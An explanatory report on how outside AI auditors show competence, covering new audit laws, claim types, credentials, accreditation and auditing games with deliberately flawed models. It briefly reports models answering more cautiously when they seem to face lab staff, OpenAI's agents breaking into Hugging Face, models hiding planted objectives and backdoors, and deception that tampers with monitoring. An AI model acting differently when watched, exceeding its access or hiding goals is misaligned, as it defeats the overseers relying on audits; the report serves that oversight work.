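# How third-party AI auditors can establish credible expertise in a fast-changing field

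## What an AI auditor vouches for and why its skill is hard to judge

A third-party AI auditor is a person or organisation outside an AI company that checks the company or its systems and reports a judgement. The audited company is usually the system's developer. Auditors who mainly test what a model can do and how it behaves are called evaluators, and some laws and papers call auditors "verifiers" or "assessors".

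On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the first American law that requires the largest developers to undergo such a check. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028 each of them must hire an outside party to audit it every year, and the lead auditor must sign the result. California and New York already had laws on safety disclosures, but only Illinois requires the audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden.

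The profession that would do this work does not exist yet. James and Chase Malackowski, co-founders of the AI assurance company AIQA Global, pointed out in The Korea Times that the Act creates no licence, registry or disciplinary board for auditors and requires only "demonstrated competence" and no shared financial interest. They would profit from a new profession, but their description matches the text of the Act. A year earlier, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described AI assurance, the wider trade of checking AI systems, as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

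Demand for external AI auditors is arriving well before 2028. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire one by 31 December 2026, but the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

### What the signature covers

An auditor's signature can stand behind a compliance claim, a test claim or a risk claim, and readers often take one for another.

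A compliance claim is that the developer did what its own rules or the law required. Illinois will mostly ask for this kind of claim. The developer publishes a safety framework, including the thresholds at which it will treat a model as potentially catastrophic, and the auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, where it deviated, and how well its internal controls work. The auditor uses the ordinary methods of auditing organisations, such as sampling records, interviewing staff, and tracing a decision from the written policy to the person who approved it. If the framework promises a safety review before every release, the auditor looks for a dated review for every release. Someone who has never trained or tested a model can do much of this work. Compliance claims are limited, however, because a developer can comply perfectly with a lax framework.

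In a test claim, the auditor vouches that a measurement is right, for example that a model fails at a certain kind of cyberattack or that a monitor catches a certain share of bad actions. This takes experimental skill, because the evaluator has to build tasks that measure the intended ability and draw out the model's best effort. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. The model may also react to the test itself. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and varied only who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models that believed they were talking to AI lab employees tended to answer more cautiously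 and to reason longer and more critically. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. An auditor who didn't know about these effects could rerun a developer's test, get the same number, and vouch for a result that holds only under test conditions.

A risk claim is a claim that the danger remaining after all safeguards is low enough to go ahead. The clearest examples are in reviews by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, of risk reports that Anthropic wrote about its own models. In a 2025 pilot, METR used capability tests, trials on models deliberately trained to misbehave, the behaviour of released models, and information about safeguards. Anthropic also gave it internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the danger that AI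 speeds up AI research itself, relied partly on an internal staff survey and internal monitoring. No single measurement can settle whether a risk is low enough, so the reviewer needs a detailed understanding of how harm could happen and what evidence should exist if the danger were real. How much risk is too much is partly a matter of values, and skill at testing models gives a reviewer no special authority on that question.

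Researchers disagree about whether one organisation should offer all of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a leading developer as both verification (confirming whether a specific claim is true) and evaluation (measuring or analysing the properties of a system or company). It includes both on the grounds that a sound test of one component can mislead about the company as a whole. Buck, in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, objects that producing facts and weighing evidence require very different skills, and finds it "pretty weird" that such papers combine them. They disagree less in practice, because Brundage and colleagues expect auditors who lack some expertise to subcontract or form consortia. Buck's distinction is still more useful to someone reading a finished report, because it prompts them to ask which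 claims the signatory had the skill to back.

The Illinois Act makes that question harder to answer because the audit covers compliance with a whole section of the Act, which also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, an auditor hired to check compliance will therefore need some view on whether the developer's published statements about risk are true.

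### Registration, licence, certification and accreditation

Official marks of approval establish very different things, as the example of a café shows. Registration puts the café on the council's list of food businesses and involves no check of the food. A licence gives the owner permission to serve wine, which would otherwise be an offence. Certification is voluntary. An outside inspector compares her kitchen with a published organic standard and, if it meets the standard, lets her print the label on the menu. Accreditation applies to the inspection firm, which a national body has examined and found competent to inspect kitchens.

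AI auditing is acquiring its own versions of these credentials. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws in September 2026, one creating a registry of auditors and the other setting standards for "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. An IVO is an auditor that the state has formally recognised as expert, so the status is close to accreditation. A federal discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, uses the same term for something stricter. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), under the draft a federal centre would license IVOs, and large developers would have to retain a licensed one twice a year. "Registered", "certified" and "accredited" are easy to confuse, but registration need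 not show any skill, since the café owner could register before she had cooked a meal.

### Who does the work now

The large accounting and consulting firms know how to audit an organisation against a written set of controls, which is the form of audit the Illinois law prescribes. They also have many staff and a reputation to protect, but they lack an audit method that builds in knowledge of frontier models. The Malackowskis think hiring the talent will be the easy part, and recent investment plans suggest they are right. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such capacity over five years.

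Certification and inspection firms are used to checking a product against a published standard. Underwriters Laboratories, the best-known American example, began in 1894 in a Chicago laboratory that tested electrical equipment when faulty wiring was burning down buildings. Such firms often hold accreditation themselves. Avani Desai, who runs one of them, the assessment firm Schellman, asks in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, but Schellman has an interest in the answer because it sells accredited AI assurance. These firms have to improvise when they lack a standard to inspect against. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standard exists for assessors who work inside a developer, and Anthropic said much the same when it announced the Accenture deal.

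Specialist evaluators have the technical depth. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks. METR will look at alignment (whether a model does what it should) and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will search for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, Goodfire will analyse models while they train, and Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. These groups are small. Apollo's team is six people for four months, according to terms the blogger Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They also come from model testing and have less practice in auditing companies. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that third-party assessments concentrated on models, with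 comparatively little coverage of how companies govern risk, and that assessors mostly had only the access of an ordinary user. Several of the paper's co-authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they are partly describing gaps in their own field.

Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release and have found problems that developers then fixed. The institutes do not need developers as paying clients. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can recruit and keep enough specialists, or adapt fast enough, to do most of the auditing themselves. They favour a largely private market under public supervision, and that conclusion depends heavily on their argument about government capacity.

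### Why skill is hard to see

In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni coined the term "credence good" for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. A driver who pays for a new gearbox, for example, may never learn whether the old one would have lasted. AI safety audits are an extreme case because the events they concern are rare. The Illinois Act defines catastrophic risk in terms of single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. If a system carried a 1% chance of such an incident each year, an auditor who approved it without examining it would appear to be right in 99 years out of 100.

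The developer, which usually pays for the audit, can watch the auditors work and notice whether their questions are sharp, but it cannot see what they missed. A state agency, an insurer or a member of the public has only the report, and a clean report can mean either a safe system or a weak audit. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 50 of every 100 systems have a serious flaw, that a careful auditor catches 80% of the flawed systems and a careless one catches 10%, and that neither raises false alarms. The careful auditor passes 60 systems, of which 10, or one in six, are flawed. The careless auditor passes 95, of which 45, or nearly half, are flawed. Their clean reports could be identical, and the careless auditor issues more of them, which appeals to developers that mainly want to pass.

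Good auditors help readers judge their work by stating its limits. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that they had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Their findings would have looked firmer if they hadn't disclosed this. Disclosure helps less when the evidence is secret. METR tries to mark where its reviews of Anthropic rest on non-public material, which shows readers how much they are taking on trust but doesn't let them check it.

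When buyers cannot judge quality, poor sellers can drive out good ones. George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* made this argument about used cars, and it also applies to audits. Suppose a careful audit costs the auditor $900,000 and is worth $1.2 million to a buyer, while a superficial audit costs $200,000 and is worth $300,000. If half the auditors are careful and nobody can tell which, a buyer will pay no more than the average value, $750,000. At that price careful auditors lose $150,000 on every job, so they cut corners or leave. Once buyers notice that only superficial audits remain, the price falls to $300,000. The market then no longer offers careful audits, even though one priced at $1 million would benefit both buyer and auditor.

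Brundage and colleagues apply this reasoning to developers. Cautious developers pay more for safety, while careless ones make the same claims and spend less. They propose auditing as the solution, but the same problem arises among auditors if nobody can tell good ones from bad ones.

For AI auditors this is still a prediction. Frontier developers are few, they buy audits repeatedly, and some of them want an auditor that outsiders trust. Zvi thinks OpenAI's access terms fall well short of what its chief executive promised, but calls the four evaluators the company chose good picks. The pressure is likely to be greater where a law makes an unwilling developer buy an audit. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement.

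Akerlof listed remedies including guarantees, brand names and licences. Brand names work because a firm with a reputation can lose it. Langenbucher, in *AI Gatekeepers*, observes that established audit and law firms have such a reputation at stake while specialist newcomers have little to lose, and concludes that newcomers can have a rational incentive to certify too generously. The argument fits an unknown start-up better than it fits METR, whose main asset is its standing among researchers.

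### Competence, neutrality and authority

An auditor is competent if it would find a problem that is there, and neutral if it would report the problem regardless of who was paying. Authority over best practice is the standing to define what counts as a proper audit. People tend to infer one of these qualities from another, but the inference is unreliable. A developer's own safety team may be the most competent tester of its models, but outsiders would have no good reason to treat it as neutral. An accounting firm with no stake in the developer may be neutral but have nobody who would notice a model behaving differently when tested.

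A body can also have authority over AI audits without the expertise to judge them. As it stood in July 2026, California's bill assigned a seven-member commission to write standards for AI audits. The state's Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge audit methods in every field from health care to cybersecurity. The Chamber represents businesses that would face those audits, but the committee analysing the bill took the objection seriously enough to suggest more staff or separate working groups.

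METR is in the opposite position. In October 2026 it described what a thorough outside assessment of a developer's AI agents would involve, including nearly the same access to code and infrastructure that an employee has. The next month OpenAI took METR on as an assessor and acknowledged, in a footnote that Mother Jones reported, that the work would be narrower than METR's proposal.

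## What an auditor must know and what credentials show

Compliance, test and risk claims call for different skills. To find out which skills an audit needs, an auditor can list everything that must be true for the audit's claim to hold, work out what evidence would prove each item false, and name the person on the team who would recognise that evidence.

### From a claim to a list of skills

Suppose a developer's safety framework contains three promises about cyber risk, and an auditor is about to sign a statement that the developer followed it. First, the developer will test every new model for hacking ability before release. Second, if a model can break into a well-defended network without human help, the developer will add filters that block attack requests and will protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Third, a named executive will approve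 each release after seeing the test results.

The audit team has four members: a lead auditor from an accounting firm, an information security auditor, a lawyer, and an evaluator on loan from a specialist group for three weeks.

| What must be true | Skill needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| The tests took place before release, on the model that customers now use | Audit evidence: tracing logs, dates and version records to their origin | Lead auditor, with the evaluator's help on versions |
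| The tests drew out the model's best effort | Model testing, including statistics | Evaluator |
| The test tasks resemble attacks on a well-defended network | Security: experience of breaking into such networks | Nobody |
| The filters stop determined users | Model testing under attack | Evaluator, as far as three weeks allow |
| Thieves cannot easily reach the weights | Security: access controls and monitoring | Information security auditor |
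| The executive saw the results before approving | Audit evidence: interviews and records | Lead auditor |
| Any departure from the framework is small enough to count as compliance | Law | Lawyer |

The second row requires more statistics than it seems to. A model that succeeds at a break-in 5.8% of the time will fail 50 times in a row in about one test out of 20, if the attempts are independent. An untrained reader who sees those 50 failures may conclude that the model can't break in, but an attacker who let it try 1,000 times could expect about 58 successes. In ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, Dan Howl of BCS, the British professional body for IT, mentions a basic grasp of statistics and Bayesian probability (the arithmetic of updating a belief on new evidence) as part of the knowledge behind AI assurance.

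No one on the team covers the third row. The information security auditor checks a company's defences against a list of controls and has never attacked a network. The evaluator can run hacking puzzles but can't tell whether they resemble the network the framework covers. The team should not sign the original sentence while this gap remains. The lead auditor could hire a penetration tester, someone companies pay to break into their systems. Or the team could sign a smaller statement that the developer ran the tests its framework lists and that the auditors did not judge whether those tests resemble real attacks. A reader could still use that statement.

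The rows also depend on one another. If a developer defends its public product well but leaves its model weights exposed, a thief can steal the weights and run the model without filters, so a good result in the fourth row means little. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the lead auditor to see the findings of any security testers, including those working under a separate contract.

Published lists of the skills auditors need overlap but differ. The practitioners whom the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed for *Going pro?* named technical knowledge, law and policy, and risk management. Brundage and colleagues name AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, plus specialist knowledge for particular risks, such as biological weapons. Research with the Alan Turing Institute for the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that auditors must also be able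 to judge a system's wider effects on society. The lists differ partly because auditors do different kinds of work. For example, someone auditing a hiring tool needs to know discrimination law but may never need to know how model weights are stolen.

There is more agreement that no one person will have all the knowledge an audit needs. The interviewees preferred a team of specialists to a generalist. But the Ada Lovelace Institute points out that the specialists then have to understand each other. In the cyber example, the lawyer cannot decide whether a departure from the framework is minor until the evaluator explains what the skipped test would have measured.

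### What the rules for certification bodies require

The most detailed published qualifications for AI auditors are for auditing AI management systems, a narrower job than the one this report covers. A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation runs some part of its work. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 describes such a system for AI, and a company can hire a certification body to confirm that it meets the standard. A further standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), sets rules for the certification bodies.

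Under those rules, each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. Each must complete 24 hours of training on auditing AI management systems. Each must also have completed at least ten audit days, or three management system audits, under a more senior auditor in the past five years. Staff who review the team's report must meet the same criteria, which reduces the risk that a reviewer approves a weak report because they don't understand it.

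Team members can divide the rest of the knowledge among themselves, but together they must know about data quality, bias, risk assessment, software development and machine learning methods. They must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system responsible for it.

A lead auditor must have taken part in every stage of at least three management system audits. ISO/IEC also expects experience of AI audits, but for up to two years after 2025, three audits of information security systems can substitute for three AI audits. This concession was probably unavoidable, because nobody has long experience of auditing against a new standard. As a result, some of the people now leading AI audits learned to audit on information security systems.

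ISO/IEC lists the subjects that auditors must know, but leaves each certification body to define how deeply they must know them. The entry rules don't require any experience of testing a frontier model. A team that met all of them could probably fill in the audit evidence rows of the cyber table but leave the model testing rows empty. Consistent with this, the standard requires every certificate to carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence about how a company manages AI, but not direct evidence about whether a given model is safe.

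The standard is stricter about access. Before the audit, the certification body must ask whether the client will withhold any confidential records, such as source code or raw data. If it concludes that it can't carry out the audit without them, it must tell the client that the audit can't go ahead.

A certification body may not outsource the audit, although it may use individual outside auditors and experts. These audits therefore can't use the kind of subcontracting that Brundage and colleagues recommend, in which a lead auditor is responsible for the whole audit. A certification body that wanted METR's skills for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit would have to engage individual METR staff rather than subcontract the testing to METR.

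### Assurance levels for frontier audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on how much confidence an audit should provide. Each level implies a different team, but the paper does not set entry rules in years and hours. It gives its cost estimates with "very high uncertainty".

| Level | Time and access | Who audits | What can still escape them | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
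| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; user-style access to several model versions, some internal information | One evaluator or a small team | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access to systems, internal records, staff interviews | Accredited evaluators, with subcontractors under a lead auditor | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
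| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models and decisions | Several accredited auditors, with an oversight body above them | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; adds hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several independent teams, probably with government involvement | Evasion methods unknown to the designers of the checks | Several million dollars a year |

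Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They judged in January 2026 that the two highest levels were not yet feasible.

Both the kind and the amount of skill required change from level to level. A good evaluator can do most of the work at AAL-1. AAL-2 also requires people who can interview staff and tell whether a decision record was tidied up afterwards. AAL-4 would need engineers who can take chips apart to look for tampering, and staff with security clearances.

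The levels also show which claims an audit can support. At AAL-1, auditors take the developer's word for most things and can't detect whether its staff depart from its written commitments. They therefore can't establish that "the developer followed its safety framework." An auditor who signs that statement after three weeks of testing a model from outside is making a claim that requires AAL-2 with only AAL-1 evidence. Anyone writing the terms of an audit under the Illinois Act could use the same reasoning to decide how much time and access to demand.

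AAL-2 assumes accredited evaluators, so Brundage and colleagues had to propose a scheme to accredit them. It would have a foundation tier covering AI systems, audit method and ethics, and additional endorsements for specialities such as cybersecurity, biosecurity or alignment. People without accreditation could still do limited technical tasks, and university researchers with the right skills could take extra training and join audits part-time. In the cyber example, a cybersecurity endorsement would roughly fill the empty third row.

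### Who checks the checkers

Certifiers of AI management systems can be accredited. One body certifies a person as an auditor, an accreditor approves the firm that employs auditors, and other accreditors review that accreditor.

First, a certification company examines individuals. PECB (2026) announced that on 18 August 2026 it became the first body accredited by UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation service, to certify people who audit AI management systems. A year earlier, the UK government had noted that no certificate in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. UKAS assessed whether PECB runs its certification scheme competently, consistently and impartially, under a standard for bodies that certify people. UKAS did not assess individual auditors, whose skill PECB still judges.

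At the second link, the accreditor assesses the firm, starting with its paperwork. For example, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form from India's accreditor of certification bodies, has the firm list its documents and fill in one column of a checklist, which now includes the requirements of ISO/IEC 42006. The accreditor's assessors complete the rest. The accreditor's staff then watch the firm at work on a real audit, which is called a witnessed assessment. UKAS reported in 2025 that it was conducting these in the UK, the United States, China and India. Seven certification bodies, including Schellman, were close to finishing the process, and 12 more had applications under way. BSI, the British standards body, which also sells certification, was the first to finish and had its accreditation by late November 2025, according to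 ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). UKAS says accreditation confirms that a certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in certifying organisations against ISO/IEC 42001.

At the third link, accreditors evaluate each other. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* describes peer evaluation against ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditors, with support from regional groups. The new body, which has existed since 1 January 2026, merges two older federations, one for laboratories and one for certification. Its members recognise each other's accreditations under a single arrangement, but DAkkS, the German accreditor, explains that certificates gain mutual recognition only where a country's law or a contract refers to that arrangement. An American state agency may give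 weight to an audit firm's claim to be UKAS-accredited, but has no duty to do so.

Of all these checks, the witnessed audit comes closest to showing whether an auditor can find real faults. An experienced assessor can notice when a team accepts an evasive answer or samples only the records the client offers. But the assessor usually doesn't know what is wrong with the client either, so if both miss a fault, the audit looks sound. A proficiency test would try the team on a case with known faults, but the competence rules in ISO/IEC 42006 don't include one. Peer review of the accreditor can't replace such a test, because it is two steps further from the client.

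A buyer could easily overlook that this chain of accreditation covers only audits of management systems. It does not cover the tests for dangerous behaviour that METR and Apollo Research run on models.

### Certificates for individuals

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). Candidates must already hold an active credential, either ISACA's main certificate, Certified Information Systems Auditor, or one from a list of alternatives. The list included the American accountant's licence and the main certificate for internal auditors before ISACA's *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites* added others, such as the qualification from the British-based accountancy body ACCA. Candidates have six months after registering to sit the exam.

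The exam for ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) credential has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and a half hours, or 100 seconds a question, according to *AAIA Exam ISACA Cerification* from the training company Global Knowledge. It covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques. *ISACA Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA)*, from the training company Digicomp, lists further requirements: experience in IT auditing or consulting, technical knowledge of AI systems, a $50 application fee, and agreement to ISACA's code of ethics. Holders renew the credential every three years through continuing education, without retaking the exam, according to O*NET OnLine's *Certification*.

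The American accountant's licence is much harder to get. States set the details, but a candidate must normally earn a degree, pass a four-part national exam, and complete a year or more of supervised work, then take continuing education to keep the licence. A state board can revoke it, and the holder then loses the right to sign audits of company accounts. The exam doesn't cover how to test a language model, but the licence does show that its holder has learned to gather evidence, document it, and refuse to sign when the evidence falls short. Those habits matter in at least two rows of the cyber table.

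An accountant who adds the AAIA has therefore shown that they know a good deal about auditing and some AI vocabulary. In 100 seconds, a candidate can show that they know what red-teaming is (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), but not that they could do it.

Other schemes come from inside the AI field. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that ForHumanity and BABL AI each train and certify auditors under their own programmes, and that the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors offers training and codes of conduct. These schemes are closer to the subject than an accountancy exam, but each organisation sets its own rules for entry, examination and renewal. ForHumanity and BABL AI also decide whether the candidates they teach pass. PECB both teaches and certifies too, but UKAS now assesses how it certifies. Someone writing admission criteria would therefore find it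 hard to treat these certificates as equivalent, and would need to compare each syllabus and exam with the rows of the claim they care about.

### What practitioners said and what the UK chose

*Going pro?*, which the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote with the Center for Democracy and Technology, provides the best evidence on how people in the field see certification. It draws on 15 semi-structured interviews, held between November 2024 and February 2025, with auditors, model evaluators, people from standards bodies, and providers of training and certificates. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common a view is, and many of the interviewees had something to sell. Several suggested that their own organisation should run certification.

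Nearly all participants wanted certification or accreditation, but they disagreed about what it should test and were unhappy with the standards it might be based on. One auditor said that a company could satisfy parts of ISO/IEC 42001 with very little effort or an enormous amount, and that you could "build a Walmart between the two". Another participant, who had a stake in certification, conceded that some certificates imply ability while others merely look nice, and that it's hard to tell which are which. That concession deserves more weight than the general enthusiasm for certification because it goes against the speaker's interest.

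The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended certificates in modular tracks, for example one for technical testing, one for risk processes and one for law. This suits audits because they require different skills. A team could show a certificate for each skill it covers, and any gap would be visible before the work began.

In September 2025 the UK government considered three ways to improve audit quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying processes such as bias audits and performance tests, or relying on accreditation of audit firms.

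It raised practical objections to certifying processes. Auditors often combine methods differently for each client, so certifying one method would show little about the whole audit. Certification is also slow and expensive. For the Common Criteria, a comparable scheme in cybersecurity, a 2021 survey found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms stayed out because of the cost. Certifying a process might also suggest a consensus on best practice that doesn't exist. Accrediting firms looked promising for later, but there were too few standards to accredit them against.

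The remaining option was to certify professionals, but the government thought it premature to set up a regulated body. It decided to develop the components first: a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information auditors need from clients. It suggested certifying auditing first because it is more mature than the rest of AI assurance. It also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods, since certifying auditors does not fix a shortage of tests.

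Progress since then has been mostly organisational. In June 2026 the government launched a consortium under BCS to do the work. techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's industry group, confirmed in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that the code and the skills framework were first-year tasks, and acknowledged that the field still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* added a process for registering practitioners to the first year's output, and left the choice between certification and registration to be explored. If the consortium keeps to its timetable, then around the middle of 2027 the UK will have an agreed list of what an AI auditor should know.

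The consortium's founding members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, but no specialist evaluator of frontier models, although the consortium also has observers and an industry advisory group. A framework from this group will probably be strong on standards and audit practice. It is less clear whether it will describe in useful detail the skill of drawing out a model's best performance.

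### The case for credentials and the case against

A credential shows buyers that an auditor meets a minimum standard. BSI (2025) warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers when it published ISO/IEC 42006 in Britain. BSI has a commercial interest in that warning because it sells accredited certification, but the worry is reasonable. Even an agency with no AI staff can check that an auditor has the years of work and the supervised audits that ISO/IEC 42006 requires, and that check alone would exclude a consultant who is new to the subject.

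Credentials can also bring duties. An ISACA certificate holder agrees to a code of ethics, and a licensed accountant answers to a state board. An auditor without a credential has a contract with the developer and perhaps a reputation to protect. If that auditor signs something misleading, a member of the public may have nobody to complain to. Two interviewees in *Going pro?* wanted regulators to act against certified auditors who break professional norms. Without such enforcement, a code of ethics depends mostly on auditors choosing to follow it, and the UK's planned code will be voluntary.

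The main argument against credentials is that they test knowledge of procedure. Exams are a good test of whether someone can name the steps of an audit, and the accreditation chain is a good test of whether a firm follows its own procedures, but neither shows that the auditor would notice a fault. Credentials can also mislead their holders. The Ada Lovelace Institute raises the case of someone who assumes a general AI certificate qualifies them to assess a system in finance or health care, and who passes a system with a danger that any specialist would have seen.

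Exams also lag behind the field. Every multiple-choice question needs one right answer, and researchers don't have one for the central questions of frontier testing, such as how many attempts, with how much computing power and which tools, are enough to conclude that a model can't carry out an attack. An examiner has to leave such questions out or pretend that they have answers. One evaluator told the Ada Lovelace Institute that the methods for testing AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models, so an auditor who had mastered the older methods would still have had to learn most of the new ones.

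When a rule fixes the audit method early, auditors can follow it and still miss serious flaws, as New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows. The law requires a bias audit based on the impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool picks 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. An interviewee in *Going pro?* objected that this measure ignores accuracy. A tool that chose candidates by lottery would score close to a perfect 1, and an auditor who knew the method thoroughly could certify that score without noticing that the tool was useless.

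Experienced evaluators may also choose not to get certified. One interviewee observed that many people already doing the work have plenty of expertise and don't need another certificate. If they don't get one, certificate holders would tend to be newcomers, and an agency that relied on the certificate would favor them over more experienced evaluators.

These objections apply most strongly to test claims and risk claims, and much less to the parts of an audit where the method is old and settled. Auditors have long known how to sample records, protect a chain of evidence and interview reluctant people, and an exam followed by supervised practice is a reasonable way to show that a person has learned these skills. In the cyber example, a credential would be good evidence of the lead auditor's expertise but weak evidence of the evaluator's, and the evaluator's past tests would be far more informative.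 Brundage and colleagues partly allow for this by letting specialists without accreditation work under an accredited lead. This demands a lot of the lead auditor, who has to know enough about model testing to recognise when a specialist's result is wrong, and no current credential tests for that.

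## Testing auditors on known cases and reading their track record

The most direct way to test whether an auditor would notice a fault is to give it a case whose faults the tester already knows. Laboratories call this proficiency testing. AI researchers have run similar trials on people and software, and the auditors have often done badly.

### From water samples to flawed models

Suppose a test provider wants to check laboratories that measure lead in drinking water. It prepares a batch of water with 10 micrograms of lead per litre, divides it into identical bottles and posts one to each laboratory without revealing the concentration. Each laboratory measures its bottle as it would a customer's and sends back the result. The provider commonly converts this result into a z-score, which is the laboratory's error divided by the spread the provider considers acceptable. If that spread is 1 microgram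 per litre, a laboratory that reports 11.5 has a z-score of 1.5, and one that reports 13.5 has a z-score of 3.5. By the usual convention, a score between -2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a laboratory that scores above 3 or below -3 must find out what went wrong.

ISO/IEC 17043 (ISO/IEC, 2023) requires proficiency testing providers to be competent and impartial and to run their schemes consistently. According to the standard, a laboratory's results can be evidence of its competence or an early sign of a problem that its staff haven't noticed.

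For AI, the sample is an ordinary language model that a tester has trained to have a flaw, such as a habit of flattering users or a hidden loyalty to one country. Several auditors get identical copies, the same tools and the same deadline, and the tester compares their reports with the planted flaw. Researchers call this an auditing game, and have mostly used such games to compare methods and seldom to grade auditors.

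The closest thing to a standing scheme was TrojAI, a programme funded by the US intelligence community's research agency. Research teams built software to detect backdoors, hidden flaws that stay dormant until a particular input triggers them (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*). The US standards agency NIST ran each team's detector on secret models and posted the scores on a public leaderboard (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020, *Trojan Detection Evaluation*). Water laboratories are tested in a very similar way. But TrojAI tested software, and an audit also depends on people who decide where to look.

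### What auditors found and missed

Most later auditing games build on the one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent played the same game. A single agent won 13% of the time and often failed because it stuck to an early theory. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, they won 42% of the time. The most valuable tools were a search engine for the model's training data and interpretability tools, which show what is going on inside a model. An auditor who can only chat with the model can't use either.

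Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test and came to a different conclusion about tools. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it doesn't admit to when asked. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses per attempt. With an ordinary chat interface, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised that to 58% without access to the model's internals. It used a second AI to write many varied prompts, run them all and give the agent the results. Interpretability tools improved results on some models and worsened them on others. One technique, meant to make the models more honest, cut success to 22.3%, partly because models reported faults they didn't have and the agent investigated them.

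The flaws mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51% on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest, and the groups differed only in how the researchers had trained them. The agent also never used one particular tool in two-thirds of the attempts that offered it. A list of the tools an auditor advertises is therefore weak evidence of skill.

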